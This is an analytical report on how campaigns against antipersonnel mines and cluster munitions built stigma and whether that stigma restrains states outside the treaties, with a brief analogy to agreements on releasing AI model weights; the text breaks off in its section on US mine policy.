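# Stigma campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions and their effect on states outside the treaties

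## The weapons, the two treaties and the states outside them

Antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions are conventional weapons that can kill people for decades after a war ends. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (also called the Ottawa Treaty) bans the mines, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans cluster munitions. Coalitions of campaign groups and middle-sized states pushed both treaties through. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and treaties do not bind states that have not joined them. Supporters claim that the bans still influence states outside the treaties by stigmatizing the weapons, so that using them damages a state's standing with other governments and the public. Sceptics think those states gave up only what they had little use for.

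### What the weapons do

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive device that its victim sets off. The Mine Ban Treaty, as published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. The ban depends on how the device is triggered. The treaty does not ban a mine that only a vehicle will set off, or a charge that a soldier fires by remote control. But the same charge becomes a banned mine if it is rigged to a tripwire, according to the *Frequently asked questions* of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

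A typical antipersonnel mine is 7 to 16 centimetres across, and the simplest models cost as little as three dollars, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Anti-personnel landmines*, a teaching unit on arms control. Armies lay them to stop the enemy from lifting antitank mines, to surround their own positions, and to slow attackers down or steer them into ground that guns already cover. Blast mines explode underfoot and destroy the lower leg. Fragmentation mines throw metal over a wider area and can injure several people at once.

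Mines endanger civilians because they stay live for years or decades and their trigger reacts to a farmer's foot as it does to a soldier's. During the Cold War, armies learned to scatter mines from aircraft and artillery in great numbers over large areas, while clearance remained slow and expensive. By the 1990s, mines were injuring or killing an estimated 26,000 people a year. Engineers built mines designed to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, but these had reliability problems, and clearing them took much the same work as clearing older models.

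The Monitor, the research body that the two campaigns run, recorded 6,929 casualties of mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, the most since 2020. This figure counts recorded cases and the older one was an estimate, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable rate of decline. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, adds that civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties whose status researchers could establish. The harm outlasts the fighting. In Syria, casualties rose by about half in 2025 as displaced people went home to contaminated land. Even the suspicion of a minefield keeps families off their fields and away from schools and clinics.

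A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens in the air and scatters many small explosive submunitions over a wide area. It harms civilians both during an attack and afterwards. In a town, the submunitions spread too widely to hit only soldiers. Many also fail to explode on landing, and these duds lie in the ground and act like mines until someone finds them. Human Rights Watch (2026), in its September summary of the Monitor's report on cluster munitions, reported at least 1,063 casualties in nine countries in 2025. Civilians made up 87 per cent of those whose status was known.

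The legal definition of a cluster munition is more technical than that of a mine. The convention, reproduced in the UK government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), defines it as a munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. The definition excludes smoke, flares, air-defence rounds, devices with purely electronic effects and a narrow class of more precise weapons. To qualify for this last exclusion, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and engage a single target, destroy itself electronically if it misses, and stop working when its battery or a similar component runs out.

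### What members promise

The two treaties have nearly the same core promise. Each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep the weapon, or to transfer it to anyone. Members also may not assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do these things. The wording leaves no exception for self-defence or a war of survival.

The Mine Ban Treaty also gives members four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their minefields, and requires them to help survivors with medical care and rehabilitation. The cluster convention allows eight years for stockpiles and ten for clearance, with extensions on request, and requires members to make violations a crime under their own law. It permits no reservations, so a state cannot join while exempting itself from an article. A member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when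 the six months run out, it must stay until the war ends.

Article 21 of the cluster convention legally obliges members to put pressure on states outside it. Members must urge these states to join, promote the treaty's norms and make their "best efforts to discourage" them from using the weapon. The same article makes a large concession to military alliances by letting members fight alongside a non-party that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use, store or transfer the weapons themselves, and they may not expressly request a cluster strike when they alone control the choice of munition. Within these limits, an American ally that has joined the convention can stay in a joint campaign in which American aircraft drop cluster bombs.

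### Who is in and who is out

The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 parties as of November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), a founding member of the mine campaign. It had 164 in March 2025. Since then, Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and five European states that fear Russia have left. AFP counts 35 states outside the treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Cuba, Syria, Myanmar and North Korea. Pakistan and South Korea are also outside it.

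The Convention on Cluster Munitions is smaller, with 112 parties. Another 12 states have signed without ratifying, and campaigners often include them when they cite a figure of 124 members. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and both Koreas are outside this treaty too, as are Türkiye and several European states, including Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Some states have joined only one of the two treaties. Türkiye and Ukraine, for example, are parties to the mine ban but not to the cluster convention.

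Some states outside the treaties still use these weapons. In the latest reporting periods the Monitor found antipersonnel mine use by Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, and cluster munition use by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Fifteen states outside the mine ban produce mines or keep the option of doing so, and eighteen outside the cluster convention produce cluster munitions, keep the option, or have never formally renounced production. Yet the four mine users are a small minority of the 35 states legally free to lay mines. The treaty can't fully explain why most of the 35 don't, since many of them had no war in which to lay mines.

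### What stigma means

The sociologist Erving Goffman defined stigma in 1963 as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, applied his idea to arms control, where two parts of it matter most. First, the disgrace comes from how a society classifies an attribute, which may itself be harmless or even useful. Second, a person feels shame only if he shares the society's beliefs, at least in part, so someone who sees nothing wrong with what he does may suffer a boycott without feeling ashamed.

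Sauer and Reveraert also draw on the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, who break stigmatisation into steps. A group with power labels a difference, ties the label to a negative stereotype, separates "us" from "them", and finally takes status and benefits away from the labelled group. This is puzzling when applied to states, because the governments doing the labelling are weaker than the ones they label. Sauer and Reveraert answer with Hannah Arendt's idea that power is the ability to act in concert. A hundred small states that agree on what is disgraceful have a power that none of them has alone. This answer is only partly convincing. Concerted condemnation can define a standard, but Link and Phelan's last step requires someone to withhold something the outsider wants, and small states may have little to withhold.

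Campaigners usually speak of stigmatising the weapon, but Sauer and Reveraert think the stigma has to reach the states that possess it, because the aim is to change how those states behave. They doubt this will happen easily with nuclear weapons, because nuclear-armed governments regard them as a sign of status. Mines and cluster munitions confer no such prestige, which should make them easier to stigmatise. Success against them is therefore weaker evidence that stigma would work against weapons that governments prize.

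Sauer and Reveraert give examples of five ways a stigmatised government can respond. It can avoid the subject, as Israel does when it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. It can reject the label, as Austrians did in 2000 when they insisted that a far-right party's entry into government was ordinary democracy. It can take pride in the supposed fault and point to a higher purpose, as nuclear powers do when they talk about deterrence. It can blame someone else, as India does when it justifies its arsenal by the threat from Pakistan and China. Or it can accept the judgment and change, as Germany did after 1945.

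Sauer and Reveraert classify every response except the last as having "little or no effect". This is fair as a judgement of conduct, but a stigma can exist, and show in how officials talk, without restraining anybody. A government that hides or excuses a weapon has recognised that other people find it shameful, unlike a government that doesn't care.

### Law, custom and social pressure

Treaties, customary law and social pressure can each constrain a state's choice of weapons. Only customary law and social pressure can constrain a state that has not joined the treaty, though public debate about mines often fails to distinguish the three.

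A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state that lays a mine breaks the Mine Ban Treaty only if it is a party.

Customary law can bind states that have joined no treaty on a matter. A customary rule forms when governments generally behave in a certain way because they regard it as a legal duty. The ICRC undertook a large study of such rules partly because in many conflicts one side has not joined the relevant treaty. Customary law on mines is limited. In *Landmines (Rules 81–83)*, a chapter of that study, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) find a rule that anyone who uses landmines must take particular care to minimise their indiscriminate effects, which regulates the weapon but leaves it lawful. The ICRC's database lists a full ban as "emerging custom", and a post on the legal site Völkerrechtsblog agrees. The post points out that Cuba, Pakistan, Israel and others openly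 claim a right to lay mines for national security, which is the opposite of accepting a duty, and concludes that no customary rule stopped the United States from loosening its mine policy. Some lawyers go further and hold that a weapon that cannot distinguish a soldier from a child is indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful for all states, including those outside the treaties. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025) reports this view as the opinion of "some", and the states that lay mines plainly don't share it.

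The remaining constraint on states outside the treaties is social pressure, including stigma. Stigma creates no duty, and no court will enforce it. It "binds" a state that never consented only in the sense that it attaches adverse consequences to an act that stays legal. Whether a government accepts those consequences depends on how severe they are and how useful the weapon is at the time. Unlike a treaty obligation, which either exists or doesn't, this kind of constraint varies in strength and can fade.

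Stigma can influence a government in several ways. Its leaders may come to believe that the weapon is wrong, or that giving it up will earn respect. F. W. de Klerk described South Africa's nuclear disarmament as part of the country's passage from pariah to accepted member of the family of nations. Voters may also put pressure on the government. Sauer and Reveraert recount how a Dutch peace group collected 40,000 signatures against nuclear weapons, which forced a parliamentary debate in 2016. The Netherlands then became the only NATO member to take part in negotiating the nuclear ban. It stayed under the American nuclear umbrella, however, so the pressure changed its diplomacy more than its defence policy.

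Campaigners can also use a government's own words to put pressure on it. They find a gap between what officials say and what they do, and criticize it until the officials narrow it. The political scientist Adam Bower calls this rhetorical entrapment and applies the idea to American mine policy in *Entrapping Gulliver*. A state that has publicly called mines a humanitarian scourge can't easily dismiss criticism based on that statement as a foreign standard.

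Bower makes the strongest general claim for the treaty's effect on states outside it. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, he argues that the Mine Ban Treaty set a new social standard and changed behaviour widely, among members and non-parties as powerful as the United States. He called mines a hard case because great powers would be expected to ignore a treaty they dislike. Even on his account, the effect is uneven. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of his book, some non-parties have partly adapted to the ban and support complete prohibition at some future date, while others look for alternative legal arrangements that would still permit mines. Bower published the argument well before the reversals of 2023 to 2026.

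### Four explanations of restraint

Restraint means not using, making or supplying a weapon despite having a reason and an opportunity to do so. When a state outside the treaties shows restraint, stigma is one possible cause, but there are at least three others.

Landmines may have little military value. Armies had generally assumed that mines were indispensable, but no public study had tested this before the ICRC and a group of military experts examined their use in wars since 1940. In 1996, before the treaty, the ICRC described their military utility as limited. It now adds that mines have barely developed since the 1990s while machines for breaching minefields have become much faster, and that drones and surveillance can guard a border better. The ICRC campaigned for the ban, so its assessment is not neutral, and the governments now ordering mines evidently disagree with it. But if it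 is even partly right, many armies would have given up their mines without being shamed into it. The timing is consistent with this, since the ban came after the Cold War, when few Western governments expected to defend a land border.

Mines and duds also endanger the side that uses them. The ICRC notes that the danger is worst in fluid combat, when troops cross ground their own forces have mined. An army faces the same danger when it advances through an area it has just hit with cluster munitions. A general who expects to attack therefore has a much stronger selfish reason to do without such weapons than one who expects to hold a fixed line.

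Alliances may also explain how states outside the treaties behave. Until 2025 every member of the European Union was a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, and so was every NATO member except the United States. A party may not assist with the use of mines, so a state outside the treaty that wants to store munitions on an ally's soil or plan operations with its staff has a practical problem, apart from any stigma. This explanation partly overlaps with stigma, since an ally may object because of legal advice or because its voters are angry, and observers can't easily tell which.

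On one public page, the ICRC says that the treaty created a stigma that sharply reduced the production, trade and use of mines, and that the number of producing countries fell from over 50 to fewer than ten. It also argues there that mines are obsolete as obstacles. Both claims may be true, but the less useful mines were, the less of their decline the stigma can explain.

### Evidence that separates them

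Counting the years in which a country laid no mines does little to show which of the four explanations is right, because all four predict such years. Their predictions differ in less ordinary circumstances.

| Source of restraint | In a war where the weapon would help | In internal records | When caught using it | When military need rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Commanders go without it, at a cost | Officials worry about reputation and public reaction | Denial, excuses, blame on the enemy | Restraint lasts a while, or ends with much justification |
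| Little military need | The case doesn't arise | Staff papers rate the weapon as marginal | Little reason to hide it | Use or production resumes quickly |
| Danger to own troops | Left out of mobile operations, kept for static defence | Reports of casualties from own mines and duds | Little reason to hide it | Depends on the kind of war expected |
| Dependence on allies | Left out of joint operations, kept for operations alone | Lawyers and diplomats cite the allies' treaty duties | Reassurance aimed at allies | Follows what the allies do |

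The best evidence for stigma is a wartime case in which a commander wanted a weapon, had it available, and accepted a military disadvantage by going without it because of what others would think. Such cases are rare. Internal records can show whether this happened, since they contain the reasons officials gave one another rather than the press. But democracies release far more of these records than other states do, and release them late, so the best-documented cases come from the governments most open to public pressure.

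Governments' denials that they used cluster munitions are easy to observe but hard to interpret. They are good evidence that the stigma exists, because a government that saw nothing shameful in the weapons would have less reason to deny using them. But governments also deny use to protect military secrets, or to avoid accusations that a particular strike was unlawful whatever the weapon. Denials are poor evidence that the stigma restrains governments, because they come after the use.

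The last column has become much easier to fill in since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Polish officials have also raised the prospect of exporting mines to allies. Both countries had been members of the mine ban, with a legal duty on top of any stigma, and both left once they saw a threat on the border. We would expect this if low military need had been much of the reason for their earlier restraint, but the evidence isn't decisive. Poland and Finland are preparing for static defence, in which mines endanger their own troops least, and they left the treaty together with neighbours and allies, so the other two rival explanations fit as well. Lebanon is evidence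 against the military-need explanation because it joined the mine ban in the middle of a conflict.

The National's listing of the United States as a possible recent user of mines can mislead. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the underlying passage of the Monitor's report. It concerns visual evidence that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines from Gator, an air-delivered system, in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. If these were only antivehicle mines, they fell outside the Mine Ban Treaty's definition, and the episode would be little evidence of whether the stigma on antipersonnel mines still holds.

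### The same question about AI models

Developers of artificial intelligence now face a choice that is similar in some ways. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and offer the model as a hosted service, which lets it watch for misuse, refuse requests and switch the model off. Or it can publish the weights for download. After such an open-weight release, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. For most models this is a useful and ordinary practice. But some governments and companies might agree never to release the weights of a model that could give serious help with, say, a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. A capable developer that stayed out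 of the agreement would be in roughly the same position as the states outside the two weapons treaties, because it would have made no promise to refrain. Could public condemnation alone deter such a developer from publishing, even when it had good commercial or political reasons to do so?

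## How the campaigns attached stigma to the weapons

As late as 1994, every government treated antipersonnel mines as legal weapons, according to *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000). Even military lawyers had paid mines little attention; by the early 1980s only one American military manual dealt with mines and the laws of war. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty that banned antipersonnel mines outright. Rutherford, a political scientist who had survived a mine explosion and campaigned for the ban, gives non-governmental organisations most of the credit. Between 2006 and 2008 a second coalition used much the same methods against cluster munitions.

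### From the first campaign to the Ottawa signing

The campaign against landmines grew out of aid work. As the proxy wars of the Cold War ended, relief and medical organisations moved into Cambodia, Angola, Mozambique and Afghanistan and found mines wherever they tried to rebuild. Six of these groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. Nonproliferation eLearning lists them as the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Medico International, Human Rights Watch, Handicap International, Physicians for Human Rights and the Mines Advisory Group. Mines were so cheap that clearance could never keep pace with them, so the groups wanted to cut off the supply and create a stigma that would make fighters who still had mines reluctant to lay them.

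The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons thought to be indiscriminate or excessively cruel, was the obvious place to seek a ban. Its protocol on mines set only minimal limits. The campaigners persuaded France to call for a review conference, which opened in Vienna in autumn 1995 and ended in Geneva in May 1996. CCW decisions require consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. The conference produced Amended Protocol II, which outlaws mines that metal detectors can't find but allows all other kinds, with tighter rules on self-neutralising devices and on marking, recording and clearing minefields.

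The talks did let campaigners get to know sympathetic officials, and some governments were already acting on their own. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995. Norway's parliament instructed its government that June to work for a complete ban, and in November Switzerland and Canada declared support for an immediate one. Canada invited like-minded states to Ottawa in October 1996 to discuss what to do next. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many delegates by inviting them back to sign a finished treaty before the end of 1997.

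This began the Ottawa Process, led by a core group of Austria, Belgium, Canada, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Sweden. Austria hosted the first drafting conference in February 1997, and regional meetings gathered support in countries with mines in the ground. At a meeting in Johannesburg in May, twenty-five African governments committed to signing the treaty. Negotiators settled the text in Oslo in September, after refusing the exceptions that the United States wanted, and governments signed it in Ottawa in December, about fourteen months after the process began. Rutherford notes that the treaty entered into force in March 1999, faster than any major international agreement before it.

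### Changing what people argued about

The best-known scholarly account of the campaign against landmines is Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Price, a political scientist, chose mines because they were a hard case for the idea that activists can change what governments want. Researchers had shown activists doing this on human rights and the environment, but generally assumed that states decided for themselves what their security required. Price argues that campaigners taught states to see their security interests differently. He identifies four techniques: spreading information, building networks, "grafting" the new rule onto old ones, and pressing governments to justify themselves.

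The campaigners began with information about victims. Rutherford distinguishes getting an issue noticed from settling how people think about it, and he finds that large numbers and individual stories were mainly what got landmines noticed. The US State Department estimated that 59 to 69 million mines lay in the ground. Survivors spoke at meetings and took part in the diplomacy, so officials had to discuss the weapon in front of people it had maimed. The campaigners were also lucky in their timing, because arms control negotiators then had little else on their agenda, according to a Canadian diplomat close to the talks.

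The casualty figures were imprecise. Rutherford gives more than 24,000 deaths a year, which is hard to reconcile with the common estimate of 26,000 killed and injured combined, since a great many victims survive with amputations. The imprecision did not weaken the campaign's case, which depended on the harm being large and mostly civilian, and nobody seriously disputed that.

Information spread through a network that by 1999 had more than 1,400 organisations in some ninety countries. Axworthy told an NGO forum during the Oslo talks that civil society and information technology were bringing about "a profound democratization of international politics", according to Nautilus Institute's *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*. More practically, the network meant that a government could hear the same demand from its own citizens and from foreign diplomats in the same week.

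Grafting, or tying the stigma to rules that states already accepted, took more legal skill. Governments had long accepted that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause suffering out of proportion to a military purpose. The Red Cross had started to assess particular weapons against these rules in the 1970s. Campaigners argued that mines broke both. Jody Williams, the ICBL's coordinator, said that "the landmine cannot tell the difference between a soldier or a civilian". To agree with her, governments only had to admit that a familiar weapon violated a principle they already taught their troops.

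The political scientist Margarita Petrova calls this immanent critique, meaning criticism of a practice by the standards its defenders profess. *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (Petrova 2018) traces it through both campaigns. It resembles the rhetorical entrapment that Bower describes, but it relies on a government's general commitments and doesn't require earlier statements about mines. Appealing to the laws of war left those laws, and the weapons they permit, unchallenged. Some radical critics think such campaigns make the rest of war look respectable, a view Petrova rejects. Limiting the criticism in this way probably helped the campaigners, since a defence ministry could give up mines without conceding anything about artillery.

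The campaigners then reversed the burden of proof. Those who want to ban a weapon normally have to justify the ban, and armed forces hold most of the relevant knowledge. Once the civilian harm was well documented, campaigners insisted that governments justify keeping mines. Officials had to show that mines were indispensable, not just useful, or that they did little serious harm to civilians. Price compares this with the Socratic method, in which a questioner keeps asking for reasons until the other person can no longer defend their position. Rutherford likewise counts the incoherent arguments of governments opposed to the ban among the things that shaped opinion.

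The 1996 Red Cross study on the military value of mines was hard for defence ministries to dismiss as amateur work, because its author, Patrick Blagden, was a retired British brigadier and serving and former officers endorsed its findings. The study concluded that the limited military utility of mines was "far outweighed by the appalling humanitarian consequences of their use in actual conflicts". Because this conclusion weighs utility against harm, a commander who had found mines useful could still agree with it, and a government could accept it without admitting that its army had been foolish for fifty years. It also combines a military judgement with a moral one. Officers have special authority on how much a minefield delays an attack, but no more than anyone else on how many injuries that delay justifies.

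Campaigners also offered governments credit for joining. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, describes how both treaties set off a norm cascade, in which each government that accepts a rule makes it easier or more attractive for the next one to do so. As the title suggests, praise was part of this. Belgium could get credit for being first and Canada for being bold, and officials in other capitals could compete for similar recognition. Rutherford also lists competition for leadership among states as part of how the issue took shape. This suggests that the campaigns would have difficulty influencing non-parties, because praise works on governments that want to be known for humanitarian leadership, and the states that stayed out mostly had other ambitions.

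### Doing it again for cluster munitions

The 2006 war in Lebanon helped stigmatize cluster munitions, as aid workers' discoveries had helped stigmatize mines. Israel fired enormous numbers of them that summer, and people came home to villages and fields in the south covered with unexploded submunitions. The campaigner Simon Conway told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the United Nations was talking of a 40 per cent failure rate. He found that hard to believe, but said it might mean something like a million duds.

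CCW members met for another review conference that November and again could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway announced that it would start talks outside the convention and invited interested states to Oslo in February 2007. Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and in May 2008 negotiators in Dublin finished the text. *Ending Civilian Suffering* records that 107 states adopted it. The talks took fifteen months from Oslo to Dublin, about as long as the Ottawa Process.

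The second campaign, against cluster munitions, had an easier start because officials, activists and money were already in place. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviews campaigns from mines to nuclear weapons and identifies policy uncertainty, a chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships as the key conditions for success. All four were present for cluster munitions. Supporters had also come to regard the method as a general one, which they call humanitarian disarmament. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) defines it by its focus on people, its inclusive negotiations, and its use of measures to both prevent and repair harm. According to the guide, more wars and a growing disregard for international law have made the method harder to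 use.

### The M85 and the refusal of exceptions

Several governments entered the cluster munition talks wanting only a partial ban. They proposed to exempt submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism, a back-up fuse meant to blow up the device if it fails on impact. The main example was the Israeli-designed M85. Human Rights Watch notes that experts had touted it as one of the most reliable and sophisticated submunitions in existence. In Norwegian tests in 2006, slightly more than 1 per cent of M85s failed. If that rate held in war, a government could argue that the problem was old stock and that the answer was to buy better weapons.

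*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) checked this claim against evidence from Lebanon. Colin King was a bomb disposal expert, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a clearance and campaigning organisation. They examined what M85s had left behind after real strikes and, with help from the Norwegian armed forces, studied the limits of the tests. According to a summary by Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, M85s probably failed around 10 per cent of the time in combat, roughly ten times the test figure. Proving grounds offer firm, open terrain and controlled conditions, which are rare in war.

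Unexploded submunitions injured people long after the fighting. Common Dreams (2007) reported that Naemah Ghazi, 48, was picking vegetables ten metres from her back door in the border town of Blida when an M85 submunition with a self-destruct mechanism exploded under her. Campaigners could use her story to show the human harm in what might otherwise have been a technical dispute about fuses.

The 10 per cent figure is an estimate. In their slides for the negotiators, the Norwegian researchers acknowledged that the true rate could be higher or lower, but said that almost nothing supported a rate as low as 1 per cent. The M85s that Israel used were six or seven years older than those Norway had tested, and age may explain part of the gap. A defender of the weapon could argue that newer stock would fail less often.

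The campaigners' second argument was that even a low failure rate would leave many duds, because cluster munitions scatter submunitions in bulk. British forces fired about 2,000 shells at Basra in 2003, containing roughly 100,000 M85 submunitions. A 1 per cent failure rate would have left about 1,000 duds in and around the city, and a 10 per cent rate about 10,000. In its *Notice of Re-Release* of the study, Norwegian People's Aid calculates that a 1 per cent failure rate across all the cluster munitions used in southern Lebanon in 2006 would still have left about 40,000 duds. This is the better of the two arguments, because no improvement in fuses then on offer would have answered it.

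The negotiators did not exempt self-destructing submunitions. The convention's narrow exclusion for precise weapons depends on how a weapon is built and what it aims at, and sets no permitted failure rate. Ordinary self-destructing shells fall far short of its requirements. France's F.1 artillery shell held 63 submunitions of 244 grams each, all with self-destruct mechanisms. France withdrew it from service in connection with signing the convention, according to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the negotiations.

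In 2007 Britain gave up its older cluster munitions but kept the M85, arguing that its self-destruct mechanism made it acceptable. The British delegation went to the Dublin conference wanting to protect that choice. In the last days of the talks, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, including the M85. The conference adopted the treaty text soon afterwards.

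Brown's decision is good evidence that the techniques could change the policy of a government that wanted to keep a weapon. British forces had used the M85 in large numbers five years earlier, and ministers had defended it the year before. But Britain was already taking part in the talks with close allies who favoured a ban, and its own press was watching. It also kept the right to fight alongside American forces that used cluster munitions. Governments that never entered the talks faced much weaker pressure, so the British case is weak evidence of how the stigma would affect non-parties.

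### Yearly monitoring

Attention fades quickly after a treaty conference, so the mine campaign set up what is now the Monitor, which published its first annual report in 1999 and later added cluster munitions. The two treaties require members to report on themselves but impose no obligations on states that have not joined. The Monitor's researchers cover all states, so they can hold non-parties to a standard those states never accepted.

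The entries in Cluster Munition Monitor (2011) name who used the weapons. The report attributes the contamination in Bosnia and Herzegovina to Yugoslav aircraft, which dropped British-designed BL 755 bombs early in the war, and to the states in NATO's campaign, which used cluster munitions later. It also lists contamination in Western Sahara and Nagorno-Karabakh, territories whose status is disputed. For Cambodia it gives "no credible estimate, but very large", which shows how much the estimates depend on surveys that may not have been carried out.

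This kind of record maintains a stigma by making new use hard to ignore. Every autumn, journalists have a reason to write about the weapons, diplomats have a list of users to condemn, and the governments on the list have to decide whether to deny, explain or stay silent. But the record carries no penalty of its own, and a government can appear in the Monitor year after year with little consequence if no other state or customer acts on it. Campaigners have therefore also used the Monitor's findings to pressure investors in the companies that make the weapons.

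### Did the campaigns only ban what armies no longer wanted?

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and self-interest, think governments ban only weapons they can do without. On this view, the campaigners arrived just as mines and cluster munitions were losing their value, and took credit for the removal of weapons that armies would have given up anyway. Even Rutherford, who argues that the campaigners had influence, partly limits the lesson to weapons of "dubious military utility".

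FFI (2007), a report by Norway's defence research establishment, supports the objection for cluster munitions, even though Norway led the effort to ban them. FFI found that armoured units had taken measures that made cluster munitions less effective against them. Sensor-fuzed warheads, which find and attack individual vehicles, were also coming into service. FFI judged a mix of these and conventional shells to be clearly better than cluster munitions and thought the new warheads worth their high price. About six months later, the Dublin text banned ordinary cluster munitions but exempted a class of weapons designed to seek out single targets. A technically up-to-date army might have made a similar choice for its own reasons.

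In *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility*, Petrova (2010) replies that military value is itself a judgement, and that the campaigns changed it. Petrova finds that campaigners redefined the terms of the debates over both weapons by directly questioning the weapons' military effectiveness and by making humanitarian damage part of any assessment of their worth. If the weapons were judged obsolete because of an argument that campaigners started, their obsolescence can't also be the independent cause of the campaigns' success.

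Both accounts predict that armies will end up calling the weapon dispensable, so the order of events is more informative than the outcome. In 2007 the British government decided to keep the M85, and in 2008 it decided to give it up. Between those decisions, no threat disappeared and no replacement arrived, but the government faced new evidence about duds and political pressure. This favours Petrova's account, although the evidence about duds would also matter to a purely selfish army, since its own soldiers might have to advance over them.

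The objection applies better to the mine ban, because the former large producers that signed it, including Belgium, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, no longer expected a land war at home. Rutherford concedes that state interests can explain which governments signed, but argues that they can't explain why a ban reached the international agenda. Even a government with little use for mines had no reason to put diplomatic effort into outlawing them until someone made them a public scandal.

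The campaigns made most governments embarrassed to defend weapons that many armies had valued only modestly. Petrova's argument implies that this achievement is conditional, because if public debate can lower a government's estimate of a weapon's value, a frightening war in a neighboring country can raise it again.

### A strong text or a wide membership

The campaigners and their allies gave up the participation of the great powers when they left the CCW, but they gained control of the text. The rules of procedure at Oslo in 1997 allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single government could veto a total ban. However, the negotiators could not make the states with the largest stockpiles sign it.

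The practical case for the weaker text, Amended Protocol II, is that the United States, Russia and China all eventually accepted it. If a large army stops using undetectable mines and fences off its minefields, clearance teams and farmers benefit whether or not anyone feels ashamed. A total ban that the same army ignores may save nobody from its mines. States also find it harder to dismiss a rule they helped to write.

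The argument for a total ban is that it makes using the weapon easier to condemn. Under such a ban, a photograph of a freshly laid antipersonnel mine is enough to accuse whoever laid it. Under Amended Protocol II, the accuser has to find out whether a detector could pick up the mine, whether it would deactivate itself and whether anyone had marked the field, and few newspapers will follow an argument about those details. Exceptions also imply approval of the weapons they exempt. If the treaty adopted in Dublin had exempted self-destructing submunitions, the M85 would have been lawful, and its makers and users could have cited the treaty in its defence. A total ban may therefore do more to influence states that will never join it, because others can hold them to a clear standard, whereas a lenient treaty would endorse most of what they already do.

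Which effect is larger depends on whether the condemnation changes what those states do. Campaigners who chose the strong text were betting that it would. They also hedged at Dublin, where the negotiators refused to compromise on the weapon but let members fight beside allies who still used it. That concession kept Britain and most of NATO in the treaty. It also weakened one of the few practical ways members could make the weapon inconvenient for the United States, because they could no longer plausibly say they would refuse to fight beside it if it used cluster munitions.

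## The United States and antipersonnel mines

The United States is the best-documented state outside the Mine Ban Treaty. It called early for an end to antipersonnel mines but refused to sign the treaty. For a quarter of a century it still did much of what the treaty requires. Its forces laid almost no antipersonnel mines, its factories made none after 1997, and it exported none. Bower based his argument about rhetorical entrapment on this record. American restraint began to weaken in November 2024, when President Joe Biden approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine. A year later the Pentagon cancelled the rules that had confined American use of the mines to Korea.

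### From the export ban to the refusal at Oslo

In October 1992, before any treaty talks began, Congress enacted a moratorium on exports of antipersonnel mines, and it has renewed it several times since, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States*, a profile of American policy and practice. The United States had exported more than 5.6 million of these mines to 38 countries since 1969, and clearance teams in at least 28 countries have reported finding American mines. The ICBL formed only that month, so the moratorium can't be an effect of the treaty, or of a stigma that other governments already shared. The moratorium also cost little in lost sales. In 1990 the US Army paid $1.9 million for nearly 80,000 mines of one type, about $24 each. At that price, an average year's exports would have brought in roughly $6 million.

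In September 1994 the United States became the first country to call for the "eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines. Two years later President Bill Clinton ended American use of "persistent" mines everywhere except Korea. Persistent mines do not destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, and much of the later argument in Washington was about the difference between them and "non-persistent" mines. American diplomats also introduced a 1996 UN resolution urging governments to pursue a binding worldwide ban (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy*, 2024).

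At Oslo in September 1997, the American delegation asked for two main exceptions, one of them for Korea, where mines in and near the demilitarized zone were meant to slow a North Korean invasion. According to Holbrook, who argued for joining the treaty in a law journal article from about 2009, officials reasoned that without mines the allies would need many more troops and weapons on the peninsula, and more people would die if war came.

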